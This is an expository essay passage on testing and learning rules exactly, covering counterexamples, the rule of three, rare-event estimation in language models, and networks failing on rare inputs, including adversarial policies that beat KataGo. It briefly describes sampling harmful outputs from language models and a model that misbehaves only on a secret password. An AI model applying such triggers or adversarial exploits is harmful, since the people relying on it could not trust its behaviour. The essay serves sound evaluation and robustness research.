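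According to György and colleagues, Van den Broeck (2023) showed in an invited talk, *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*, that a model that starts with perfect weights can lose the exact solution when trained further on puzzles. The evidence for this striking effect is thin. His 2024 slides repeat the claim without giving any measurements, and add "we don't understand what is going on".

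György and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy loss is responsible, as in the linear case. They argue that the zero-one loss would have prevented the unlearning, and that the hinge loss might have done so too. The hinge loss falls to zero once the right answer scores higher than the others by a fixed margin. In the example with 0 and 10, it is already zero at the correct cut (taking the margin to be 1), so training would stay there. The explanation is plausible, but their demonstration uses linear classifiers and doesn't establish that the transformer unlearns for the same reason. In practice, the zero-one loss is very hard to minimise, and the hinge loss is poorly suited to predicting the next token among many.

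### What the lower bounds leave open

The bounds on sample size assume that the learner receives random examples. A teacher who chooses the examples can distinguish h≥ from h> with a single tie. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that a large enough ensemble of two-layer networks can, with high probability, learn binary addition and multiplication exactly from logarithmically many examples. These examples are designed to isolate the rules for individual bits, and the proof is for networks of infinite width.

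The bounds also allow a learner to succeed early if its default rule is the right one. For example, a learner that returns h> unless the sample contradicts it is exactly right before it receives any data if the target is h>, but if the target is h≥, it remains wrong until the first tie, which for 50-bit numbers takes about 10^15 random draws on average.

Real networks can have helpful biases of this kind. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train transformers to follow a chain of links. Training favoured an efficient algorithm that follows the chain step by step, although much less efficient algorithms also solve the task. Transformers trained only on problems of at most four steps generalised to problems of up to eleven. The experiment measured accuracy on a sample of those longer problems, so it does not establish that the transformers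 solve all of them.

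## Why does one counterexample refute a claim about all inputs when no number of passed tests proves it?

The claim that h is correct on every input is false if h(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one x in X, so finding one such x refutes it, whatever h does on the other inputs. A passed test rules out an error only on the input tested, so h could still be wrong on any untested input.

Suppose a tester has checked a comparison routine on 65,535 of the 65,536 strings made of two eight-bit numbers, and it was right every time. Two functions still fit the results: the comparison rule, and the function that differs from it only on the unchecked string. Testing the last string shows which one the routine computes, provided it always gives the same answer to the same input. So tests can prove a claim about all inputs in a finite domain, but only if they cover every input.

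In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), Dijkstra considered a machine that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 1.8 × 10^16, and at a few tens of microseconds each they would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The "never" is too strong for a domain of 65,536 strings, but it holds whenever nothing beyond the tests constrains the untested inputs. (A proof about the program's structure can supply such a constraint and let a few checks stand for the rest.)

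Popper had made the same point about science in 1934, in the book later translated as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. No set of statements about particular cases implies a universal law, but a single such statement can contradict one. This asymmetry comes entirely from the logical form of the claim. It reverses for the claim that a function fails on some input, because one failure proves that claim and passed tests refute it only if they cover every input.

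### What a clean record shows

Passed tests do say something about how often a function fails. Let p be its failure rate under D, and suppose it passes n independent tests drawn from D. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the failure rates that make a clean record unlikely, set this equal to 5% and solve for p:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 tests all pass, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The 95% means that if the rate were any higher, all 300 tests would pass less than 5% of the time.

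The shortcut that compares only the first four bits of each number fails on 2.9% of pairs, and it passes 100 random tests about 5% of the time, as the rule predicts. Even when the rule's bound is correct, a function can make a huge number of errors. Suppose a tester runs a function that checks for "strictly larger" instead of "at least as large" on a billion random pairs of 50-bit numbers. The function will almost certainly pass every test. The tester can then correctly bound its failure rate at 3 in a billion, but the function is wrong on all 1.1 × 10^15 ties.

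For systems that must almost never fail, testing would take too long to establish even a bound on the failure rate. A common target for catastrophic failures in passenger aircraft is 10^−9 per flight hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), so the rule of three requires t ≈ 3/λ hours without a failure. For the aircraft target, that is 3 × 10^9 hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 342 years.

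Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot feasibly show that software meets the very low failure rates life-critical systems require. They also rejected the popular alternative of running several independently written versions of the program and multiplying their failure rates. Two versions that each fail once in about 30,000 hours would together meet a target of one failure in a billion hours if their failures were independent, but showing independence to that precision takes as much testing as checking the target directly.

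Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If all values of the failure rate λ are about equally plausible beforehand, then after t hours without a failure the probability density for λ is t · e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over this density gives exactly one half, so a system that has run for ten years without a failure has an even chance of running for another ten without one.

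### The Bayesian reply

The calculations so far give the hypothesis "this function never fails" no special standing. A Bayesian can give it some. Let the prior probability of a zero failure rate be 1/2, and spread the other half evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. If the rate is zero, n passes are certain. If it is not, their average probability is the integral of (1 − p)^n from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a zero failure rate after n passes is

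(1/2) / (1/2 + (1/2) · 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

After 999 passed tests, the probability that the claim holds for every input is 0.999. The logical asymmetry remains, because passes only move this probability towards 1, while a single failure reduces it to zero. But Bayesians are right that passed tests can be strong evidence for a universal claim.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the other half of the prior is spread over nonzero failure rates. Spreading it evenly puts only a thousandth of it on rates below 0.1%, so the 999 passes mostly count against high failure rates, which are not the worrying ones in a trained system. If the other half instead gives equal weight to each factor of ten from 10^−9 up to 1, a rate between one in a billion and one in 100 million is as plausible as one between 10% and 100%. Then 999 passes raise the probability of a zero rate only from 0.5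 to 0.61, and reaching 0.999 takes about 2.6 billion passes, close to the 3 billion that the rule of three requires for a bound of 10^−9.

A zero failure rate is also weaker than correctness, because it allows errors that occur with probability zero. Suppose the function that compares only the last four bits receives only numbers below 16. The Bayesian's confidence in a zero failure rate will rightly rise towards 1, but the function will still be wrong on many larger numbers.

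### Can a universal law have a positive probability?

The calculation depended on giving a zero failure rate a positive probability at the start. If the prior is instead spread evenly over failure rates from 0 to 1, the probability that the next test passes after n passes is again (n + 1)/(n + 2), a formula due to Laplace. But the probability that the next m tests all pass is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 999 passes, that probability is 0.999 for the next test, one half for the next thousand, and about one in a thousand for the next million. It goes to zero as m grows, so under this prior the claim that infinitely many inputs all pass has probability zero, no matter how many tests have passed.

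Carnap faced this problem in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where his favoured measures gave every universal law about an infinite universe a probability of zero. His answer, in effect, replaced a claim of correctness with a claim of accuracy. He argued that people who use a law need it to hold only in the next case or the next few, and the probability of that can be high.

Hintikka's *A Two-Dimensional Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1966) assigns positive prior probabilities to general statements about which kinds of things exist. If only certain kinds keep appearing in an infinite universe, the probability that no others exist approaches 1. A parameter sets how much evidence this takes, and letting it go to infinity gives Carnap's methods, which assign universal laws probability zero in such a universe. Hintikka and Carnap could therefore see the same million passed tests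 and disagree about the law because they started from different priors, and the tests can't show which prior was right.

Formal learning theory, a branch of epistemology, studies whether a method of forming beliefs eventually settles on the truth, without using probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* compares two ornithologists who want to know whether all ravens are black. The bold one believes it after seeing the first black raven and stops believing it if a raven of another colour appears. The sceptic believes only what the observations imply. If every observed raven is black, forever, the bold one is right from the start and the sceptic never answers the question. If a white raven turns up, both get it right. The bold method settles on the right answer in every case, but its user can't know that it has done so unless a non-black raven appears.

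The same reasoning supports preferring simple rules over contrived ones that fit the same data. One contrived rule is the earlier function that returns n for the numbers 1 to 10 and 3,628,811 for 11. A learner could always conjecture a function of this kind, with the break just beyond the latest observation, as in Goodman's puzzle about emeralds that are green until some date and blue afterwards. If the true rule is "return n", that learner never arrives at it. A learner who conjectures "return n" until it fails will arrive at the truth whether or not the break exists, provided that the only possibilities are "return n" and a known list of such breaks. With other lists of possibilities, the analysis can favour the contrived rule. The analysis also covers only what the learner eventually observes. According to the encyclopedia, some ravens may stay hidden forever, and the learner likewise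 never observes inputs outside the support of D.

### Conjectures that failed late

A universal claim in mathematics can pass an enormous number of checks and still be false. Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). The first failure is at n = 906,150,257, so checking the first 900 million cases in order would have found nothing wrong.

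To refute a claim about all inputs, it is enough to prove that a counterexample exists, which is sometimes easier than finding one. The Mertens conjecture is about the whole numbers from 1 to n that have no repeated prime factor. The conjecture is that for every n above 1, the count of those with an even number of prime factors and the count of those with an odd number differ by less than √n. Computers have confirmed this up to 10^16, but Odlyzko and te Riele proved in 1985 that it fails somewhere, without identifying a specific n where it does.

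The third case concerns π(x), the number of primes up to x, and the logarithmic integral li(x), a formula that approximates it. In every table computed so far, up to about 10^19, li(x) is slightly too large, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too small infinitely often. The first reversal probably occurs near 1.4 × 10^316.

| Claim | Checked without a failure | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
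| Pólya's | First 906,150,256 numbers | 906,150,257 |
| Mertens's | Up to 10^16 | Somewhere larger, location unknown |
| li(x) is always above π(x) | Up to about 10^19 | Probably first near 1.4 × 10^316 |

Mathematicians ran these checks from the smallest numbers up, because it is impossible to draw a whole number at random with every number equally likely. The rule of three assumes random tests, so it does not apply here, and the small numbers turned out to be unrepresentative. These famous examples are also a biased selection, since mathematicians have since proved plenty of other conjectures that held for small numbers.

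Counterexamples can also be small and still hard to find. Ivanisvili and Xie (2025), in *Counterexample to Majority Optimality in NICD with Erasures*, asked the language model GPT-5 Pro to look for counterexamples in a public list of open problems. In one problem, a sender has an odd number of random bits, and each bit reaches the receiver with some probability below one half. The receiver must guess the value of a yes-or-no function of all the bits, where the function is "yes" exactly half the time. The open question was whether majority vote is always the easiest such function to guess. The model proposed an easier function of five bits, essentially a weighted vote in which two bits count three times and three bits count once. When each bit gets through with probability 0.4, the receiver guesses the weighted vote correctly 71.51% of the time and the ordinary majority 71.45% of the time.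 Readers can confirm both figures with a page of arithmetic, without relying on the model.

### No general way to compute when to stop

If someone could have calculated in advance how far to check, they could have settled Pólya's conjecture by checking up to that limit. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) prove that no algorithm can calculate such a limit in general, even for quite simple machines. The machines they study, which they call grid agents, are controllers with finitely many internal states that move around an unlimited grid of cells. At each step, an agent reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol there, and either moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. Its trace is the record of everything it read, wrote and did.

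For any two grid agents, there is some length L such that if their traces agree on all inputs up to length L, they agree on all inputs. If the agents never differ, any L will do. If they do differ, L can be the length of the shortest input that separates them. However, no algorithm can compute such an L for every pair of agents from their descriptions. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve this problem in every case.

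1. Take any program N and any input w for it.
2. Build two agents that, on an input of length k, both simulate the first k steps of N on w, making identical visible moves throughout. If N halts within those k steps, the agents finish with different actions. Otherwise they finish with the same one.
3. Both agents stop on every input, and they agree on all inputs exactly when N never halts on w.
4. Suppose an algorithm could compute L for these agents. Run both of them on every input up to length L, which is a finite number of runs that all come to an end. If the traces agree everywhere, N never halts. If they differ somewhere, N halts. This would solve the halting problem, so the algorithm cannot exist.

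For example, let N check Pólya's conjecture for n = 2, 3, 4, ... and halt at the first failure, which is n = 906,150,257. The two agents behave identically on every input too short for the simulation to reach that number, and differ on all longer inputs. If N instead searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, nobody knows whether the agents ever differ, because Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists, is unproven. Computing L for this pair would reduce Goldbach's conjecture to a finite calculation.

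The theorem does not rule out a proof for a particular pair of agents, and Papazov and colleagues give such proofs for controllers they extracted from trained networks. The theorem also depends on the grid being unlimited. For finite-state machines that only read a string and produce output, an algorithm can decide whether two machines are equivalent. But even an ordinary machine can pass many tests and still be wrong. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state controller for binary addition, with three more states than the correct one, that produces the right trace for every pair of numbers with up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones.

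### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A developer who can't prove that failures never happen may still want to know how rare they are. If a system answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it produces one harmful answer a day on average. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes the problem of estimating such probabilities when random sampling is too slow. If the failure rate is far below 1/n, n random tests will almost always show no failures, whether the rate is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

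One remedy is importance sampling, which draws inputs from another distribution Q that produces failures more often. It corrects for the change by weighting each failing input x by D(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. The average over draws from Q then equals the failure rate under D, as long as Q can produce every failing input that D can.

With 20-bit numbers, the function that is wrong only on ties has a failure rate of 2^−20 under uniform inputs, or about one in a million. If Q picks a random tie half the time and a uniformly random pair the other half, about half the draws from Q are failures, each with a weight of about 2 × 2^−20. A thousand draws from Q estimate the failure rate to within about 3%. Plain sampling would need about a billion draws for the same precision.

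That Q works because its designer knew about the ties. Suppose the function also fails whenever the first 16 bits of the left number are all zeros. This makes its true failure rate 17 times higher, but a thousand draws from Q will miss every new failure outside the ties 99.2% of the time, and the estimate will stay at one in a million. In the other 0.8% of cases, each such failure has a weight of 2, so even one makes the estimate more than 100 times too high. The estimate is right on average, but almost every individual estimate is wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in language models under the name "under-coverage".

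Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on three small transformers, with up to four layers. For eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings or Spanish words, they estimated how often a given rare token would be the model's most likely next token. They chose tokens for which this probability was between 10^−9 and 10^−5, as measured on 2^32 random inputs, but gave each estimation method only 2^16 runs of the model. Importance sampling, which used the model's gradients to find inputs that favour the rare token, did best. However, the test differed greatly from the failures that matter in practice, because each input token was independent of the others and the behaviour to detect was a single token, which a developer could filter out.

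Importance sampling also requires finding failures before counting them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model computing SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives an easy estimate of that hash's probability. This motivated their other approach, which works on the model's internal activations. They split each sampled activation vector into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. With 2^16 samples, this yields 2^32 synthetic vectors, enough to see events of probability 10^−9 even if none occur in the real samples. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than a simple baseline.

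The recombination method's weakness is that it assumes the two parts are independent, when the procedure only makes them uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that it mostly overestimates, while importance sampling often finds no failures and returns zero. Their own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For instance, an event of probability 10^−9 can be split into nine stages of probability 1/10 each. At each stage, the algorithm keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, generates new ones near them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the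 recombination method could win because it tends to overestimate. That heavier penalty may be right for a safety audit, but the best estimator depends on which mistake is worse.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the same chain of stages to prompts, so they need no access to the model's internals. They estimated how often twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers, and how often ten of the twelve fall into repetition. As few as 200 queries sufficed. They use a second model to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, which gives them a distribution over prompts. Changing the second model changes both this distribution and the probabilities. They state that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

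Language models can also fail rarely because most of them choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one later. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random answers sampled per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Importance sampling, with a deliberately unsafe version of each model as Q, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But even innocent rewording of a request could change its probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording does little to predict the probability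 for another.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst query in a deployment much larger than the evaluation. For each test query, they measure the probability p that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. In their data, −log p for the riskiest query, the one with the highest p, follows a power law in the number of queries. For example, if the riskiest query has p = 10^−8 among 100 queries and 10^−4 among 1,000, the exponent has halved with ten times as many queries. If it keeps halving at that rate, the riskiest query will have p = 10^−2 among 10,000 and 10^−1 among 100,000. A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 queries could therefore forecast that a deployment of 100,000 will contain a query that fails one time in ten.

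Forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on evaluations of 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of the misuse tests. That's impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but it assumes that the deployed queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the risk keeps growing in the same way beyond the data. The fit uses only the ten riskiest test queries. If a model misbehaves only on one exact password, every other query has zero probability of triggering the misbehavior, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

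### What a counterexample leaves open

A refutation is only as certain as the judgement that the answer was wrong. That judgement is easy to make reliably when the task is comparing two numbers, but harder when the question is whether text is harmful. Angell and colleagues relied on a trained classifier to decide which answers were harmful. If the classifier errs, a "counterexample" may be an acceptable answer, and even rare errors will add up over 10,000 samples per request.

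A counterexample does not show how often a function fails. The pair 16 and 17 refutes the first-four-bits shortcut, which is wrong on 1,920 strings, but it would also refute a function that is wrong only on that pair. If one of n random tests fails, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 4.7/n. If the tester found the failure by deliberate search, it proves only that the rate is at least the probability of that one input, which may be zero. Even infinitely many counterexamples can be rare. Littlewood proved that there are infinitely many counterexamples to the claim that li(x) exceeds π(x), but Rubinstein and Sarnak calculated in 1994, under standard unproved hypotheses, that they make up only about 0.000026% of the numbers on a logarithmic scale.

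A narrower claim may also survive the counterexample. The pair 4 and 4 refutes the claim that the "strictly larger" function correctly decides, for every pair, whether the left number is at least as large as the right. But the function does decide this correctly for all pairs of different numbers. This narrower claim is still universal, so it needs its own proof, and a single counterexample would refute it.

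A claim can be weakened until no counterexample can refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "all but finitely many swans are white", which is consistent with any number of black swans seen so far. Someone who keeps this claim until the evidence contradicts it will never give it up, even if every swan from now on is black. A better rule is to switch to "all but finitely many are black" once more than 70% of the observed swans are black, and to switch back if the majority reverses. If one of the two claims is true, this rule eventually settles on it.

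A single failure does not refute the claim that at most 1% of inputs drawn from D produce an error. Even a thousand failures found by deliberate search may be consistent with it. Thirty failures in 1,000 random draws from D are also logically consistent with the claim, but if it were true, 30 or more failures would occur in fewer than one in a million such tests.

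## What do accurate networks do on rare and unseen inputs?

The arguments so far show that an accurate network can be wrong on rare and unseen inputs, but not that it will be. Researchers have checked whether networks do get such inputs wrong, using arithmetic, logic puzzles, the board game Go and language models.

### Three networks that agree up to 20 bits

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the Neural GPU, a network for learning procedures such as addition from examples. It copies the input into a grid of numbers, then updates the whole grid in rounds, one for each symbol of the input. Longer inputs therefore get more computation, as they do when a person adds on paper.

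The Neural GPU and two older kinds of network were trained to add binary numbers of up to 20 bits, then tested on longer numbers. An answer counted as right only if every bit was right.

| Bits per number | Neural GPU | Recurrent network with a stack | Recurrent network with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
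| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Every number longer than 20 bits was outside the support of the training distribution. The tests at 20 bits did not reveal the differences that appeared on longer numbers. The Neural GPU also multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without error, and Kaiser and Sutskever wrote that it generalizes perfectly, "at least as far as we were able to test". These were the best results from 729 training runs with different settings and random seeds, and usually only a few of the runs worked at 2,000 bits.

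### Long carries

In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) trained models that solved more than 99% of random additions with numbers much longer than those in training, but failed far more often when a carry had to move across many columns. In 99,999,999 + 1, for example, a carry starts in the last column and passes through the other seven.

Random numbers rarely produce carries that pass through many columns. In decimal, a column's outgoing carry depends on its incoming carry only if its two digits add up to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten. The chance of a carry passing through k columns is therefore about 10^−k. In binary, one digit must be 0 and the other 1, which happens half the time, so the chance is about 2^−k.

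The binary models typically failed once a carry had to travel more than 20 steps, and most decimal models stopped working reliably after six. By a rough count, about four in a million random additions of two 100-digit decimal numbers include a carry that passes through seven or more further columns. A network that failed on all of those would still be right on 99.9996% of random tests. About one in 2,100 random pairs of 2,000-bit numbers has a carry that passes through 20 or more further columns. If Kaiser and Sutskever drew their test numbers at random, even a perfect score on several hundred of them would have been little evidence that a model could handle long carries.

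Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition model with 1,121 different random seeds to see how much luck was involved. For 94% of the models, the error rate passed 50% at a carry length between seven and nine digits. About 5% of the models handled carries of at least 33 digits, 1% handled at least 52, and the best one handled 112. A rough extrapolation suggested that finding one that could carry across 1,000 digits would take 200 million attempts.

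The training numbers had 20 digits, so carries of seven to nine digits could occur in training but were very rare. By the same rough count, a random 20-digit addition includes a carry through seven more columns about six times in ten million. When Price and colleagues put more long carries into the training data, the trained model usually got 20-digit carries right. It still failed on 30-digit ones, which were unseen in training because no pair of 20-digit numbers can produce them.

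Another experiment shows that training error can be a poor guide to error on longer inputs. Price and colleagues trained about 15 copies of the Neural GPU on each of 13 tasks. With medium-sized networks, 99% of the runs got below 1% error on the training data, but only 53% did so on longer inputs. Adding batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the numbers inside a network during training, raised the first figure to 100% but cut the second to 24%.

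### Two times two with 198 extra zeros

One multiplication model with less than 1% error on random pairs of 100-digit numbers multiplied 2 by 2 correctly but got the answer wrong when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Leading zeros don't change a number's value, so a person would find both versions equally easy. One randomly trained model failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits when they were padded like this.

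The padded numbers were longer than anything in training, but so were the random 100-digit numbers that the model multiplied correctly. Being outside the support of the training distribution therefore isn't enough to explain the failures. The padded pairs are also extremely rare among 100-digit inputs, since the chance that two random numbers both start with 99 zeros is 10^−198. No feasible amount of random testing at that length would find them.

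Models trained from different seeds failed on different padded pairs, so averaging several models' outputs removes these errors. Averaging does not fix the errors on long carries, because the models consistently fail on those together. Checking whether several networks agree would therefore catch the first kind of error but miss the second.

### The same puzzles at different frequencies

Zhang and colleagues gave BERT logic puzzles from two generators. Both generators could produce the same puzzles, and they differed only in how often they produced each one.

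A puzzle might consist of the facts that Alice is smart and cautious, the rule "if smart and cautious, then sad", and the question of whether Alice is sad. A simple procedure called forward chaining solves all of the puzzles. It finds rules whose conditions are all known facts, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats until the query is among the facts or nothing new follows. Zhang and colleagues worked out weights by hand that make BERT do exactly this. The first layer reads the puzzle, and each later layer carries out one round. The standard 12-layer version can do at least ten rounds, and the puzzles need at most six.

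BERT learned something else in training. The table gives its accuracy by the number of reasoning steps a puzzle requires. "Rules first" and "answers first" refer to what each generator picks first.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
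| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Answers first, modified | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

The last two rows matter most because an engineer would naturally try combining the two sources of data. This worked on puzzles from both original generators. But when Zhang and colleagues changed the answers-first generator slightly, so that its puzzles tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step puzzles fell to little better than guessing.

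### Why counting rules helps

Zhang and colleagues blame what they call statistical features, which are properties of a puzzle that correlate with its answer without being the reason for it. The simplest is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make an unprovable query provable but never the reverse, so puzzles with more rules more often have the answer "yes". In the rules-first data, the answer was "yes" for 49.9% of the puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A network can raise its average accuracy just by counting rules. The strength of the correlation varies between generators, so a guess that works well for one may work badly for another.

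To test whether BERT used the number of rules as a shortcut, they built a balanced version of the rules-first data. For every number of rules up to 80, half of the puzzles had the answer "yes" and half had "no". On six-step puzzles, BERT trained on the original data scored 95.5% on the original test set but only 88.3% on the balanced one. BERT trained on the balanced data did better on the answers-first puzzles, scoring 68.1% instead of 57.3% on those with six steps. This is good evidence that BERT used the number of rules, or something closely tied to it. But balancing the data recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy BERT lost between rules-first and answers-first puzzles.

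Removing many features at once quickly becomes expensive. Balancing a dataset means throwing away examples with the more common answer, so a stronger correlation leaves less data. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many times more puzzles they would have to generate for one particular combination of features:

| Puzzles with | Share with answer "yes" | Puzzles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
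| ...and rules of a certain average length | 97.5% | 20 times as many |
| ...and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times as many |

In the last row, only 0.9% of the puzzles have the answer "no". Keeping all of these and an equal number with the answer "yes" leaves 1.8% of the data, or about 1 in 55.6 puzzles. There are countless other features, including combinations that no human would think of.

This argument concerns only how much work one method takes, and a cleverer generator might do better, for instance by producing pairs of nearly identical puzzles with opposite answers. But no generator could remove every predictive feature, because the result of forward chaining is itself a feature of the puzzle and predicts the answer perfectly. A designer would have to remove all the wrong features and leave the right one, without knowing in advance what the wrong ones are.

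### Writing out the steps

György and colleagues repeated the experiment by training a ten-layer transformer from scratch on rules-first puzzles, but in one version they included every step of forward chaining in the training examples. The network had to write down the known facts, a rule that applied to them, the new fact that followed, and the updated list of facts, and repeat this until it reached an answer. This gave the network a series of easy problems instead of a hard one that required six steps of internal reasoning before it answered.

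With the written steps, the network's accuracy was 1.0 on rules-first puzzles and 0.999 on answers-first puzzles, although it had never trained on the second kind. The change in frequencies between the two kinds had reduced BERT to near-guessing. When the network had to answer directly, it did much worse on both.

György and colleagues point out that this is still not exact learning. They tested on 2,048 random puzzles, so 0.999 means the network got at least one wrong. By the rule of three, even the perfect score on the rules-first puzzles only supports a failure rate below about 0.15%. Their puzzles were also smaller, with at most 40 rules instead of the original 120. Still, this is the most successful repair in any of these experiments, and it came from changing what the network had to learn rather than from adding more puzzles of the kind it failed on.

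### Beating a superhuman Go program

The previous experiments used networks that learned one small task, but Go programs are far more capable. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". With 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than the best humans.

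Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. Once KataGo had a hand-written rule against passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

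They then trained another adversary against the protected version of KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

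The adversary loses to human amateurs at Go. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make winning virtually impossible.

Nobody can compute the best move in most Go positions, so KataGo's moves usually can't be checked against a known right answer. But losing a ring of stones to an opponent that amateurs can beat is clearly a blunder, and human players can see the capture coming. Such ring positions were presumably very rare or absent in KataGo's training games. Go players had used the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness.

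The adversary steers the game towards positions where KataGo fails, so the 97.3% figure does not estimate how often KataGo blunders in normal play. The adversary is searching for an input distribution that maximizes KataGo's expected loss. KataGo's strong average performance against ordinary opponents did not limit how large that loss could be.

### What happened to the defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, which put rings inside the support of the training distribution. This worked against the original adversary, which eventually won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits, still using rings but building them slightly differently.

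*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others, training new adversaries for each.

| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
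| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round defence, the researchers repeatedly trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo won almost all its games against the earlier adversaries. But the last adversary, which used about a quarter as much computing power as the defence, still won 42% of its games. A new adversary, trained without access to the intermediate versions and with less than 5% of the defence's computing power, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

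The last row shows a test of a suggestion from KataGo's developer. He suspected that KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, and it had the same weakness. At 512 visits, the new program even lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The convolutional design is therefore an unlikely cause, although the researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

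Nearly all the successful attacks used rings, but the rings varied in size, location or the stones inside them. A human who understands the trick finds these variations about equally easy to handle. The retrained networks seem to have learned to handle the versions they had seen, and the new adversaries found others. One adversary used a completely different attack, which got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but was less effective when KataGo searched more.

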